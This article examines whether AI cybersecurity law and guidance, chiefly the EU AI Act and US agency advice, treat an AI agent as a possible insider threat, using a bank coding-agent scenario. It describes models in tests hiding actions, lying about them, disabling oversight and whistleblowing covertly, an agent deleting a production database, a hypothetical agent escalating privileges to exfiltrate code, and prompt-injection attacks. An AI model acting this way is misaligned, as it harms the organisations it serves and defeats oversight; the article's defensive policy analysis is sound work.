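# Do AI cybersecurity requirements treat the model itself as a possible threat actor?

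## Threat actors, insiders and misaligned models

Cybersecurity requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, standards and official guidance on how developers and users should protect AI systems. Most follow the pattern of rules for ordinary software, which focus on attackers such as data thieves, saboteurs and hostile states. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the aims their makers intended, have also raised the possibility that a model that holds passwords, opens files and runs programs could misuse that access itself, with no attacker involved.

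This possibility mainly concerns AI agents, which are models with tools that let them take actions as well as produce text. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides what to do with it, but an agent may already have sent a message or deleted a file.

### What a threat model contains

Security planning starts from a threat model, a statement of what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, and what access and abilities it assumes the attackers have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers the attack and defence sides of a system, an application or a piece of data. Threat actors are the people, groups or other agents on the attack side.

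Suppose a bank uses a coding agent to maintain its payment software. The agent has its own account on the bank's network and a digital token that proves its identity, and it can open customer files because some of its tests need realistic data. The bank's threat model would list the assets to protect, including customer records, source code and the payment system. It would also list threat actors, who might include criminals who sell personal data and an employee with a grudge, and state what the bank assumes each can do. The criminals can email staff and probe the public website but have no password, while the employee has a password and knows where the files are. The bank uses these assumptions to decide which safeguards to spend money on. A firewall, for example, helps against the criminals but does very little against the employee. If an actor is missing from the list, nobody designs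 a safeguard against it, although one meant for another actor may happen to work. The coding agent is clearly an asset, since a criminal might want to steal or corrupt it, but regulators and researchers disagree about whether it should also be listed as a threat actor.

There is more agreement about what counts as harm. Security practitioners protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read it, and is lost when a customer file leaves the bank. Integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, and is lost when someone falsifies a balance. Availability means that the people who need it can access it, and is lost when someone deletes a database.

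US federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The definition does not mention an attacker. If the coding agent sends a customer file out of the bank without authority, the loss of confidentiality is an incident whatever the reason. *Key Practices* uses "cybersecurity incident" when information or a system is the target, and a different term when an AI system is the source of the harm.

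### Security, safety and misalignment

Engineers usually distinguish security from safety by the cause of the harm. Security deals with harm caused by an adversary, and safety with harm caused by failures such as a worn part, a software bug or an operator's mistake. The two require different reasoning. A safety engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks and add a second one, because two independent valves will rarely stick in the same hour. That calculation doesn't help against an adversary who adapts to the defenses, as a burglar does by trying the back door because the front door has a good lock.

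Work on AI is divided in the same way. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) approach the subject from personnel security, the discipline of managing risks from trusted staff. They find that people already think about technical security risks to AI systems, threats to users' safety if the systems malfunction, and the help AI might give to bad actors. They think hardly anyone was seriously considering how an organisation protects itself from an AI system that it has trusted with access. They consider conventional cybersecurity necessary against outside attacks on AI, but believe it cannot solve that problem.

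*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, defines a model as misaligned when its goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. A model can meet this definition without consciousness or ill will, but a wrong output alone is not enough, and the memo treats mistakes separately.

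Misalignment is partly a safety problem and partly a security problem. It starts as a safety problem, because training can produce a model with unintended goals without anyone having attacked it. Its consequences, however, can look much more like an attack. Pistillo and colleagues list behaviour that researchers have observed in tests, including covert attempts to reach restricted tools, false accounts of what the model had done, and attempts to disable oversight. The US agencies advise operators to design controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which security engineers ordinarily assume about an intruder. If a model tries another route when the first one is closed, two safeguards no longer fail independently, and a safety estimate that assumes they do is too optimistic.

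How often deployed models would act this way is a separate question. Pistillo and colleagues caution that bad behaviour in a controlled adversarial test does not necessarily carry over to deployment.

It is also unclear whether "actor" is the right word for software. Martin and Mercer (early 2025) deny that language models scheme or deceive as people do, and attribute misleading outputs to statistical prediction from ambiguous prompts. In one of their examples, a model playing a stock trader in a test acted on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager, although the prompts had suggested that management disapproved of insider trading. In their view, this disapproval did not affect how the model pursued its assigned goal of making money, because the model did not draw the inference about keeping the job that any employee would.

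Their explanation may be right, but a bank that loses its customer file suffers the same loss whether or not the software had anything one could call a purpose. Martin and Mercer seem to accept this, since they keep "intentionality" as a category for AI systems but give it a weaker meaning, which can cover a system's design, its instructions, or behaviour that emerges without being in either. That meaning is enough for a threat model, because the planner needs to know what the system may do and which controls it may get round.

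### Insider risk

Security already has a category, insider threat, for harm by someone who did not have to break in. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which develops US government policy on the subject, describes it as the threat from a person who misuses or betrays authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly". Both adverbs also appear in its 2012 policy, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, and in the NIST glossary's definition of *insider threat*. The US Department of Commerce defines "insider risk" in nearly identical words. All these definitions concern harm to the security of the United States. The task force also has a definition for organisations in general, which appears in *Insider Threat Mitigation*. It covers harm to the insider's own organisation, so it can apply to a bank as well as a ministry.

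Pistillo and colleagues reduce the concept of an insider to two elements: authorised access to information, systems, people or other resources, and actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. Authorised access distinguishes insiders from outside attackers and explains why perimeter defences do little to stop them. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* includes negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, and accidental ones, who might mistype an email address and send a sensitive document to a competitor. Only intentional insiders act for gain or out of a grievance. CISA also lists collusion, in which an insider works with somebody outside, and threats from contractors and vendors.

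Definitions differ on when a person becomes an insider. Martin and Mercer reserve the word for someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Britain's national authority for personnel security, the NPSA, long had a similar definition, under which an insider was someone who exploited legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. In 2023 it changed the definition to any person who has or once had authorised access or knowledge, which Martin and Mercer remark makes everyone an insider. CISA's definition is similarly broad. Under the narrow definition, the bank's coding agent could become an insider only by behaving harmfully or having something like an intention to, whereas under the broad one it would be an insider from the day it received its token.

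However, the CISA and NPSA definitions both begin with "any person". Martin and Mercer think this is easy to fix, because their own definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". CISA has not made that change so far. It revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI is about people using AI to manipulate or deceive.

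### One transfer, four causes

The bank's security team finds a log entry showing that at 02:14 the coding agent's account opened a file of customer names and account numbers and sent it to an address outside the bank. The token was valid, the account had permission to read the file, and the network allowed the transfer. At least four different events could explain this entry.

A criminal may have stolen the token, perhaps from a configuration file that a programmer left exposed, and used it to log in as the agent. In that case, this was an ordinary break-in and the model had no part in the transfer.

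The agent may instead have sent the file because of a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in material a model reads and that the model then follows as an instruction. The model's action then serves the attacker's purpose. Here, the text might be in a comment inside a software library that the agent opened while working. Martin and Mercer give the example of an injected prompt telling a system to forget its earlier instructions and hand over senior managers' salaries.

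The third possibility is that the agent made a mistake. A programmer asked it to test an export function, and it mistook an outside address in an old sample file for the test server's. Such mistakes can do serious damage. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a case at PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses. An agent on a routine task ran into mismatched credentials and responded by deleting an entire production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

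Finally, the transfer may have served an aim of the model's own. In this version, the agent found what looked like fraud in the customer records and sent the file to a journalist, though nobody at the bank had asked for or allowed this. Pistillo and colleagues count covert whistleblowing among the misaligned behaviours that researchers have seen in tests. Although an outsider might approve of the act, it is misaligned in the sense defined above because the bank did not intend it. It also falls under insider risk, which does not depend on whether insiders believe they are doing right.

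Martin and Mercer treat intentionality and external influence as separate variables, and the bank's case shows why they need both. An outsider directs events in the theft and the injection but not in the other two cases, so ruling out an outsider doesn't establish whether the agent made a mistake or pursued a goal. Some cases, such as a backdoored model, are harder to classify. An attacker deliberately built hidden behaviour into the model, so the aim is in the model but came from outside. NIST, NSA and CISA group backdoors with prompt injections, as actions that an adversary instructed.

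The log entry can be identical in all four cases, because the account, file, destination and time it records are the same. Practitioners already face this difficulty with human staff. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-software vendor SailPoint, calls it "incredibly difficult" to tell malice, human error and a compromised account apart when the credentials are legitimate, and he extends the point to AI agents. SailPoint sells products for this problem, but there is reason to accept the point without relying on Booth, since a valid token identifies the account that acted but not the reason for the action.

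Closer monitoring can detect a problem without identifying its cause. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* advises learning each account's normal pattern and investigating departures from it. An alarm for unfamiliar destinations might well have caught the bank's transfer, but it would have sounded for any of the four causes. Other records could help narrow down the cause. A login from a strange machine suggests theft, and planted text may still be in the library the agent read. A mistake and an aim of the model's own are harder to tell apart, since both arise inside the model. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator would naturally turn to that text. Martin and Mercer warn against taking it as a literal record of how the model reached its conclusion, though they add that people's explanations of their own conduct have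 the same weakness. Many organisations would not get this far in an investigation. FedScoop cites a US defence agency's bulletin in which 44% of the organisations surveyed had little or no visibility into what their AI agents do.

The bank will still want to know the cause, because the repair depends on it. If someone stole the token, issuing a new one shuts out the thief. A new token doesn't stop an injection while the planted text is still in the library. It also doesn't help if the model acted on an aim of its own, because the same model receives the new token.

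### Four views of what security rules should do

The outside-attacker view is that cybersecurity duties should address people who attack the system, and other duties should address the system's own failures. Supporters of the cause-neutral view would limit an agent's access in the same way whether it misbehaves because of an attack, an error or misalignment. The insider view is that an organisation should manage a model with privileged access as a possible insider threat, much as it manages trusted staff. Supporters of the alignment-first view argue that security measures can contain misalignment but cannot remove it, so alignment needs its own requirements.

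## Rules written against outside attackers: Article 15 and secure-by-design guidance

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the clearest legal example of the outside-attacker view. The Act bans a few uses of AI, places almost no duties on most others, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which are allowed even though they could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 contains the cybersecurity requirement for these systems, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models.

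In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observe that earlier legal work had paid little attention to the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions, and they identify legal challenges and shortcomings in them. Article 15 does not apply yet, so courts have not clarified it. Whether it covers misconduct by the model itself therefore depends mostly on how one reads its wording.

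### Scope and dates

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include marking exams, screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if that law requires an independent body to assess the product.

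The bank's coding agent maintains payment software, which is not obviously a listed use, and the agent is unlikely to count as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, excludes systems whose only role is something like automation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Article 15 therefore probably does not apply to the agent, however much access the bank gives it. This seriously limits the Act as a security law for agents, because it classifies systems by their use, and a coding agent with a modest purpose can have access to almost everything.

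Suppose the software company that sold the agent to the bank also designed it to score loan applications from individuals. Annex III covers that use, so the agent is a high-risk system. The company is the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or places it on the market. The bank is the deployer, the term for whoever uses the system under their own authority. If the company had sold the agent only for coding and the bank had decided on its own to score loans with it, Article 25 would make the bank the provider instead.

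The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. If a type and model of system was on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only once the provider significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that the bank bought in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 15 for years. A provider that replaced the underlying model would find it harder to argue that the design was the same.

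Delays to harmonised standards were a main reason for the postponement. European standards bodies write these documents at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one can presume its system meets the matching legal requirement. In July 2026 the legislators still described the standards for high-risk systems as late, along with official guidance and the national enforcement authorities. Without a cybersecurity standard, a provider must decide for itself what Article 15 means by an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. *The risk of unreliable standards* raises a related concern about general-purpose models, for which the Act leaves the "adequate level" of protection to codes of practice and whatever standards exist.

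### Who the attacker is in paragraph 5

The Omnibus left Article 15 unchanged. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The first sentence of paragraph 5, which covers cybersecurity, requires them to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*).

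In this sentence, the AI system is the target of the attack. It has to withstand other people's attempts to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. Counting the system as one of the third parties would be a very strained reading, because a lawyer would have to argue that it tries to alter its own outputs by exploiting its own weaknesses, and that the law requires it to be resilient against itself.

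Other parts of the Act support the ordinary reading of "third party". Article 25, for example, requires a provider to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies components for its system, and a model cannot sign one. The word "unauthorised" is also hard to apply to the bank's agent, because the bank gave it an account, a token and permission to open customer files.

The wording is harder to apply when the attacker is a second AI system. Another firm's agent might probe the bank's scoring system and find a way to change its results. If the firm told it to do so, the firm is the third party and the agent is its tool. If nobody told it to, there is arguably no third party, even though the bank's system would need the same defences. The wording also fits human insiders badly. A bank employee who corrupts the training data is not obviously a third party, although a court might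 well say the act was unauthorised.

The rest of paragraph 5 depends less on who the attacker is. Its second sentence only requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. The third lists weaknesses specific to AI that these solutions have to address where appropriate, and most of the items are recognisable attacks:

- In data poisoning, someone manipulates the data from which a model learns. A fraudster might slip false repayment records into the bank's data, so that the model learns to favour applicants like him.
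- Model poisoning does the same to ready-made components that go into training, such as a model that the provider downloaded and built on.
- Adversarial examples, also called model evasion, are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. A loan application with oddly formatted figures might get a better score than the same figures written normally.
- Confidentiality attacks extract information that should stay secret, for example by questioning a model until it reveals details of the customers in its training data.

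The last item on the list, "model flaws", is not an attack. An argument that Article 15 covers misalignment would probably start here. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions is surely a flaw, and the sentence requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to the things it lists. On this reading, the provider of the bank's agent would have a cybersecurity duty to look for such tendencies, even if no attacker could exploit them.

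The narrower reading seems stronger. The sentence begins by referring to vulnerabilities, which in security are weaknesses that somebody can exploit, and paragraph 5 has already identified that somebody as an outsider. On this reading, a flaw matters because it lets an outsider in, as when a model follows any instruction it finds in a document. Still, the legislators could have written "exploitable flaws" and did not, which leaves at least some room to argue for the broader reading once the requirement applies.

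Recital 76 describes the attacker more explicitly. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help people interpret a law but create no duties of their own. Holistic AI's *Recital 76* contains a copy of the text, which describes cybersecurity as protecting systems against "malicious third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. "Malicious" is narrower than "unauthorised", since a student who breaks into the scoring system out of curiosity has no permission but may mean no harm. In other respects the recital is wider than paragraph 5, because it mentions attempts to change a system's behaviour or compromise its security properties, and it covers weaknesses in the surrounding computer infrastructure as well as in the model. It also specifies that providers should act.

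The same assumption appears in a provision that the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in 2026. Under this provision, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law with security requirements for products that contain software or connect to networks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77*, the risk assessment for this purpose should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance. The recital leaves the robustness and accuracy requirements unchanged, so a provider can use compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to cover attacks but must still show separately that the system copes with its own failures.

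### A definition without an attacker

Another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, defines cyber threats without reference to an actor. The Act, which governs the EU's cybersecurity agency and certification schemes, defines a cyber threat as "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could harm network and information systems, their users or other people (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025). This would cover a flood in a data centre, and also an agent that deletes a database, whatever led it to do so.

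Regulation (EU) 2025/38, which concerns cooperation on large cyber incidents, adopts the same definition by reference, according to its text on EUR-Lex. The Council of the EU, however, describes cyber threats more narrowly to the public, as "any malicious activity" aimed at the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. That description excludes floods, and also AI agents unless one is willing to call software malicious.

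The wider definition does not change what Article 15 requires, because Article 15 never uses the term "cyber threat". It does show that the legislators had a broader concept available and that the reference to third parties in paragraph 5 is specific to this requirement. The definition may change, since the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes to repeal and replace the 2019 law.

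### The bank's four causes

At 02:14 the agent's account sent a customer file out of the bank. Of the four possible causes, prompt injection falls most clearly under paragraph 5. In that case, an outsider would have planted text in a software library to change what the agent did, and the vulnerability would be the agent's tendency to follow such text. The paragraph's list of attacks does not mention prompt injection, but it covers inputs designed to make a model err, which include planted text, and the list is not exhaustive.

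A stolen token is less straightforward because the outsider logged in with the AI system's credentials without tampering with the model or altering its outputs. Recital 76 helps bring this under Article 15 because it also covers the system's other digital assets and the infrastructure around it. Even so, if one of the bank's programmers left the token in an exposed file, the provider could fairly say that it had designed a resilient system and that the bank had failed to protect the token.

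Paragraph 5 does not cover the agent's mistake about the test server's address, or an agent that sends the file to a journalist on its own initiative, because no outsider attempted an attack in either case. It does cover a backdoor that an attacker planted by tampering with the data or components used in training, even though the harmful behaviour eventually comes from the model. Coverage thus depends on whether an outsider was responsible at any stage, regardless of where in the system the behaviour arises.

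The cause of an incident matters more after the incident than at the design stage. A provider has to make its system resilient before any incident, and it can do so without knowing what will cause a future log entry. Afterwards, the log is identical in all four cases, so an authority that suspected a breach of paragraph 5 would first have to find evidence of an outsider.

The provider may also protect against the other causes by accident. In a report written before the Act was adopted, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023) acknowledged that the available techniques for securing AI models have limitations, but concluded that a system could often comply anyway if measures outside the model reduced the risk effectively. For the bank's agent, such measures might include a filter on outgoing files or a short list of addresses to which it can send data. An address list would stop an agent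 hijacked by prompt injection, as well as one that was confused or trying to send files to a journalist. The Centre also warned that compliance might not be feasible for some high-risk systems based on emerging AI technologies.

### What the Act does about failures

On the outside-attacker view, a model's own failures fall under other provisions, and the AI Act has several. The European Parliament and Council describe the high-risk requirements as a response to risks that include "unpredictable model behaviour" and, separately, vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties. Sending the file to a journalist seems to belong under the first.

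Paragraph 4 of Article 15 is the closest counterpart to paragraph 5. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies that occur inside them or in their environment, particularly through interaction with people or other systems. The agent's confusion over an old sample file fits this description well. The paragraph also covers systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs can become inputs for later decisions. For example, if the bank's agent wrongly refuses a group of applicants, the bank never finds out that they would have repaid, and the next round of training may reinforce the error.

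It is less certain whether a model's own aim counts as an error, fault or inconsistency. From the provider's side it plausibly does, since the system does something its provider did not intend. But a model that consistently pursues the wrong aim is not malfunctioning in the way a cracked sensor is, since its reasoning and tools may all work perfectly.

Paragraph 4 suggests technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. This suits the cracked sensor better than a model with an unwanted aim. If the bank uses a second copy of the model to check the first, both may fail together, because they come from the same training and may share the same aim. A backup of the data is more useful, but only if the agent cannot reach it, as the agent at PocketOS could.

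Article 9 goes further because it covers risks in general, whether or not they involve an attacker or a fault. The European Commission's *Article 9*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires a risk management system throughout the lifecycle of a high-risk AI system. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. They must also evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse and any that emerge after release. They must then remove or reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those they cannot remove, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

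Misuse in this sense comes from what people do with a system or from its interaction with other systems. An agent that abuses its own access would fit more naturally under the first duty, to identify the risks that the system itself can pose. Published test results and the US agencies' advice to operators have made it harder for a provider to argue that such behaviour is too speculative to foresee.

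However, Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A leak of customer records affects people's right to data protection, but a leak of the bank's own source code may affect nobody's fundamental rights, even though the bank's security team would consider it a disaster.

The other difficulty is testing for an agent's possible misconduct. Article 9 requires providers to test systems before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. This works well for credit scoring, because a provider can run ten thousand old applications through the system and count the errors. The chance that an agent will send a file to a journalist is harder to measure this way, because it may depend on what the agent finds in the records. A test whose records contain nothing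 to prompt the leak would not reveal the risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, is meant to address risks that persist despite the other requirements. Under it, the people in charge of a high-risk system should be able to monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's autonomy as well as its risks, so an agent that acts alone should get more oversight than a program that only recommends a score.

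A supervisor who sees the agent open thousands of customer files can stop it without knowing the cause. But the transfer happened at 02:14 and may have taken a second. A stop button could prevent the next transfer, but it can't undo the disclosure of a file that a stranger has already read. Article 14 also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and a supervisor who has watched an agent behave well for months is likely to have it.

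Article 14 also does not expressly require the stop button to work against a system that resists it. A careful provider would infer that requirement from the rule that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". But a designer who expects an uncooperative agent will build a different button from one who expects a stuck machine, and would keep the controls on a separate computer that the agent cannot access.

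### The adversary in secure-by-design guidance

Secure by design means the maker of a product builds security in from the start rather than leaving customers to add it. As the EU's law developed, so did official guidance on applying this principle to AI. The guidance is mostly voluntary, but it covers many systems that Article 15 does not, including a coding agent with no high-risk use.

One such document is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that run AI systems made by somebody else, as the bank does. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* lists the document's goals as improving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, reducing known vulnerabilities, and protecting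 against, detecting and responding to "malicious activity" directed at the systems and their data. The NSA centre that produced the document is responsible for staying ahead of adversaries' tactics and techniques.

Much of the advice assumes this kind of attacker. Organisations should restrict access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. They should watch for unauthorised changes to its configuration and for repeated queries that might be an attempt to extract information. They should also have outside experts try to break into the system before it goes live. These measures are sensible for a bank worried about criminals, but they have little to do with the model's own conduct.

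Some of the advice also applies to harm that comes from the AI system itself. Industrial Cyber reports that the agencies recommend secure-by-design principles and a zero trust architecture to manage risks "to and from the AI system". Zero trust means assuming that a breach has happened or will happen, and so trusting no account merely because it is inside the network. The guidance also recommends least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs, and logs of the system's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. If the bank had followed this advice, the agent might never have had access to real customer files. The team would also have had more evidence than one line in a log, whichever cause it was investigating.

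The agencies also mention insider threats, but in connection with software that analyses the behaviour of users and other entities on a network to find "insider threats and other malicious activities". An agent's account could show up in such an analysis, since it is on the network like any other. But a team that expects malice may misread the finding and could spend a week searching for a person behind the account when there is none.

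Another recommendation is that organisations require the main developer of an AI system to supply a threat model for it. The developer knows far more about the model, so an organisation could not easily produce an equivalent itself. However, the organisation also inherits the developer's omissions. If the developer considered theft, poisoning and prompt injection but never the model's own conduct, the organisation may design its boundaries around only those threats.

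Other guidance from the period addressed the same kind of adversary. In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA led international guidelines on secure AI development, which explain how attackers can exploit weaknesses in machine learning to make systems behave in unintended ways. The UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, calls for threat modelling that addresses attacks such as data poisoning, and the European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on it the same year. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Because it covers attacks, it has no natural place for an event without an attacker, and an organisation would be mistaken to use it as a complete list of what can go wrong.

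### The case for keeping the model off the list

One good reason to write security rules against outside attackers is that testers can simulate their attacks. A tester can put a hundred false records into the training data, submit a manipulated loan application or plant an instruction in a software library, and then count how often the system fails. The provider can fix any failures, and the tester can run the same test again. Testing whether a model has aims of its own is much harder, and the results may not apply to its ordinary work.

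The advantage is a matter of degree. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity among them. Tests cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of, and a system that withstands last year's prompt injections may fail against this year's. Even so, "resilient against planted instructions" is specific enough that a provider and an inspector can dispute whether a system meets it.

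The attacker-based approach also keeps responsibility with people and companies. When a criminal poisons a model, the criminal is to blame for the attack, and the provider is responsible for any weakness it should have fixed. If the law listed the model as a threat actor, a provider might describe its own product the way companies describe hackers, as a hostile force that got past reasonable defences. Customers would be unlikely to accept that excuse from a carmaker whose brakes had failed. Treating misbehaviour as a defect in the system makes it clear that the provider has to fix it.

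Finally, security engineers know how to defend a system against intruders, but few of them are trained to find out what a model has learned to pursue. The Act gives that problem to others in Articles 9, 14 and 15(4), under headings that do not require anyone to decide whether software can be malicious. A single duty to secure the system against everything, including itself, might leave both groups unsure where their work ends.

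### An agent that breaks the rules unprompted

The division works only if the other provisions cover what paragraph 5 leaves out. In a variation on the bank's case, the agent has been told to use only its own account, but one night its tests are running too slowly to finish by morning. It finds an administrator's password in a forgotten configuration file, uses it to raise its own permissions, and copies the bank's source code to a faster server outside the network. No outsider is involved, the agent has not mistaken one address for another, and the instruction it ignored was clear.

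This is an ordinary break-in, except that the intruder was the AI agent itself. The agent exploited a vulnerability, gained unauthorized access and took confidential material out of the bank. The break-in would meet the US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which does not require an attacker. Article 15(5) does not cover it, because no third party was involved. It could have happened even if the provider had passed every test for poisoning, evasion and injection and made full use of the shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act.

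The other provisions cover this case only in part. Paragraph 4 applies if disobedience counts as a fault, which is arguable, but redundancy would not have helped. Article 9 required the provider to consider the risk only if it threatened health, safety or fundamental rights, and the loss of source code probably did not. If the agent had copied the loan files instead, the provider would clearly have had to consider that risk. Article 14 would have given a supervisor a way to stop the agent, but no supervisor was awake. All of this assumes that the agent also scores loans. If it had only maintained payment software, as it did at first, probably none of these provisions would have applied.

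A defender of the outside-attacker view can fairly reply that the AI Act was never meant to be the bank's whole security policy. The bank left an administrator's password in a file, and rules on how banks protect their networks should have made it fix that long before it bought an agent. But this reply applies equally to a thief who finds the password, so it no longer depends on who the attacker is. The protection comes from controls on the password, the permissions and the outgoing connection, and the bank would want the same controls against a person or an AI model.

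## Securing AI agents whatever makes them misbehave

Supporters of the cause-neutral view base their case on this overlap between controls. If one control stops a thief, a program acting in error and a program with an aim of its own, the bank can install it without deciding which to expect. They therefore favour rules on what the agent's account can read, change and send, for how long, and with whose approval.

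### The confused deputy

Computer security had a version of this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates source code into machine-executable form, and name a file to receive debugging output. University of Texas course slides with the same title explain what could go wrong. The compiler recorded how much computing time each customer used, so it had permission to write to the billing file, but customers did not. A customer could name the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

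A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. At Tymshare, the compiler had the customer's permission to write in the customer's directory and the system's permission to write to the billing file. The operating system did not check which permission applied, so nobody needed to steal a password. The episode convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify a file and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which customers did not have.

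Prompt injection turns an AI agent into a confused deputy, and an agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. The compiler had one vulnerable input, the file name, and a programmer could have added a check for it. An agent reads text from many places, and a language model cannot reliably tell which text contains instructions it should follow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that attackers can embed instructions in web pages, database records and responses from other programs, among other places. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, an attacker typically needs only to supply some input or host content that the agent will read. Agents also often hold tokens for email, payment and cloud services.

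*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments by sending the agent carefully worded requests. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out every step. In the bank's case, the agent that read the comment in the software library could open customer files that whoever planted the comment could not.

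Filters that look for planted instructions help, but the six agencies expect input controls to reduce such risks only partially. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to minimise its impact once it has happened. Many of the limits that contain a hijacked agent also contain one that misbehaves without being attacked, so work on limiting the impact leads towards controls that apply whatever the cause.

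### Four controls at the bank

The six agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. They also recommend a register of trusted agents, so that the network can refuse any agent not on it. These measures alone would not have prevented the bank's 02:14 transfer, which came from an account the bank recognised. But if several agents had shared that account, the bank could not have told from the log which one to stop, and cancelling a stolen token would have halted them all.

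Booth and colleagues at NIST also want to link each agent to the person it acts for. Their draft, published for comment in February 2026, describes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. One of these standards is OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with a limited token instead of the user's password. This delegation resembles Hardy's remedy. The programmer who asked the bank's agent to test an export function probably had no right to send customer files outside the bank. If the agent had been limited to the programmer's rights, the transfer would have failed whether it came from planted text, a mistake or an aim of the model's own. A thief with the token would have faced the same limit. Delegation helps much less if the programmer is an administrator who can do almost anything.

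Short-lived credentials are mainly useful against theft. The agencies advise organisations to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, so a criminal who found the token in a configuration file a week later could not use it. In the other three cases, the agent is still working and has a valid credential. The agencies also advise issuing a credential for each high-impact action when it is needed, which helps more in these cases because the agent would have to request a new one before exporting a file.

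Least privilege would protect the bank most, whichever of the four causes applied. The bank could have given the agent invented customer records for testing and let it connect only to the test server. A thief would then have found no real account numbers. The agent could not have opened the file requested in the planted text or reached the mistaken address. It would also have had no real customer records in which to suspect fraud and no way to contact a journalist.

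Deciding what the minimum is is harder. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A coding agent's needs change with each bug, unlike those of a payroll program that uses the same few files every month. Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, since two files that are harmless separately may be revealing together. Galluzzo (2026), a co-author of the paper, reports over 600 formal responses to it in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November 2026 talk.

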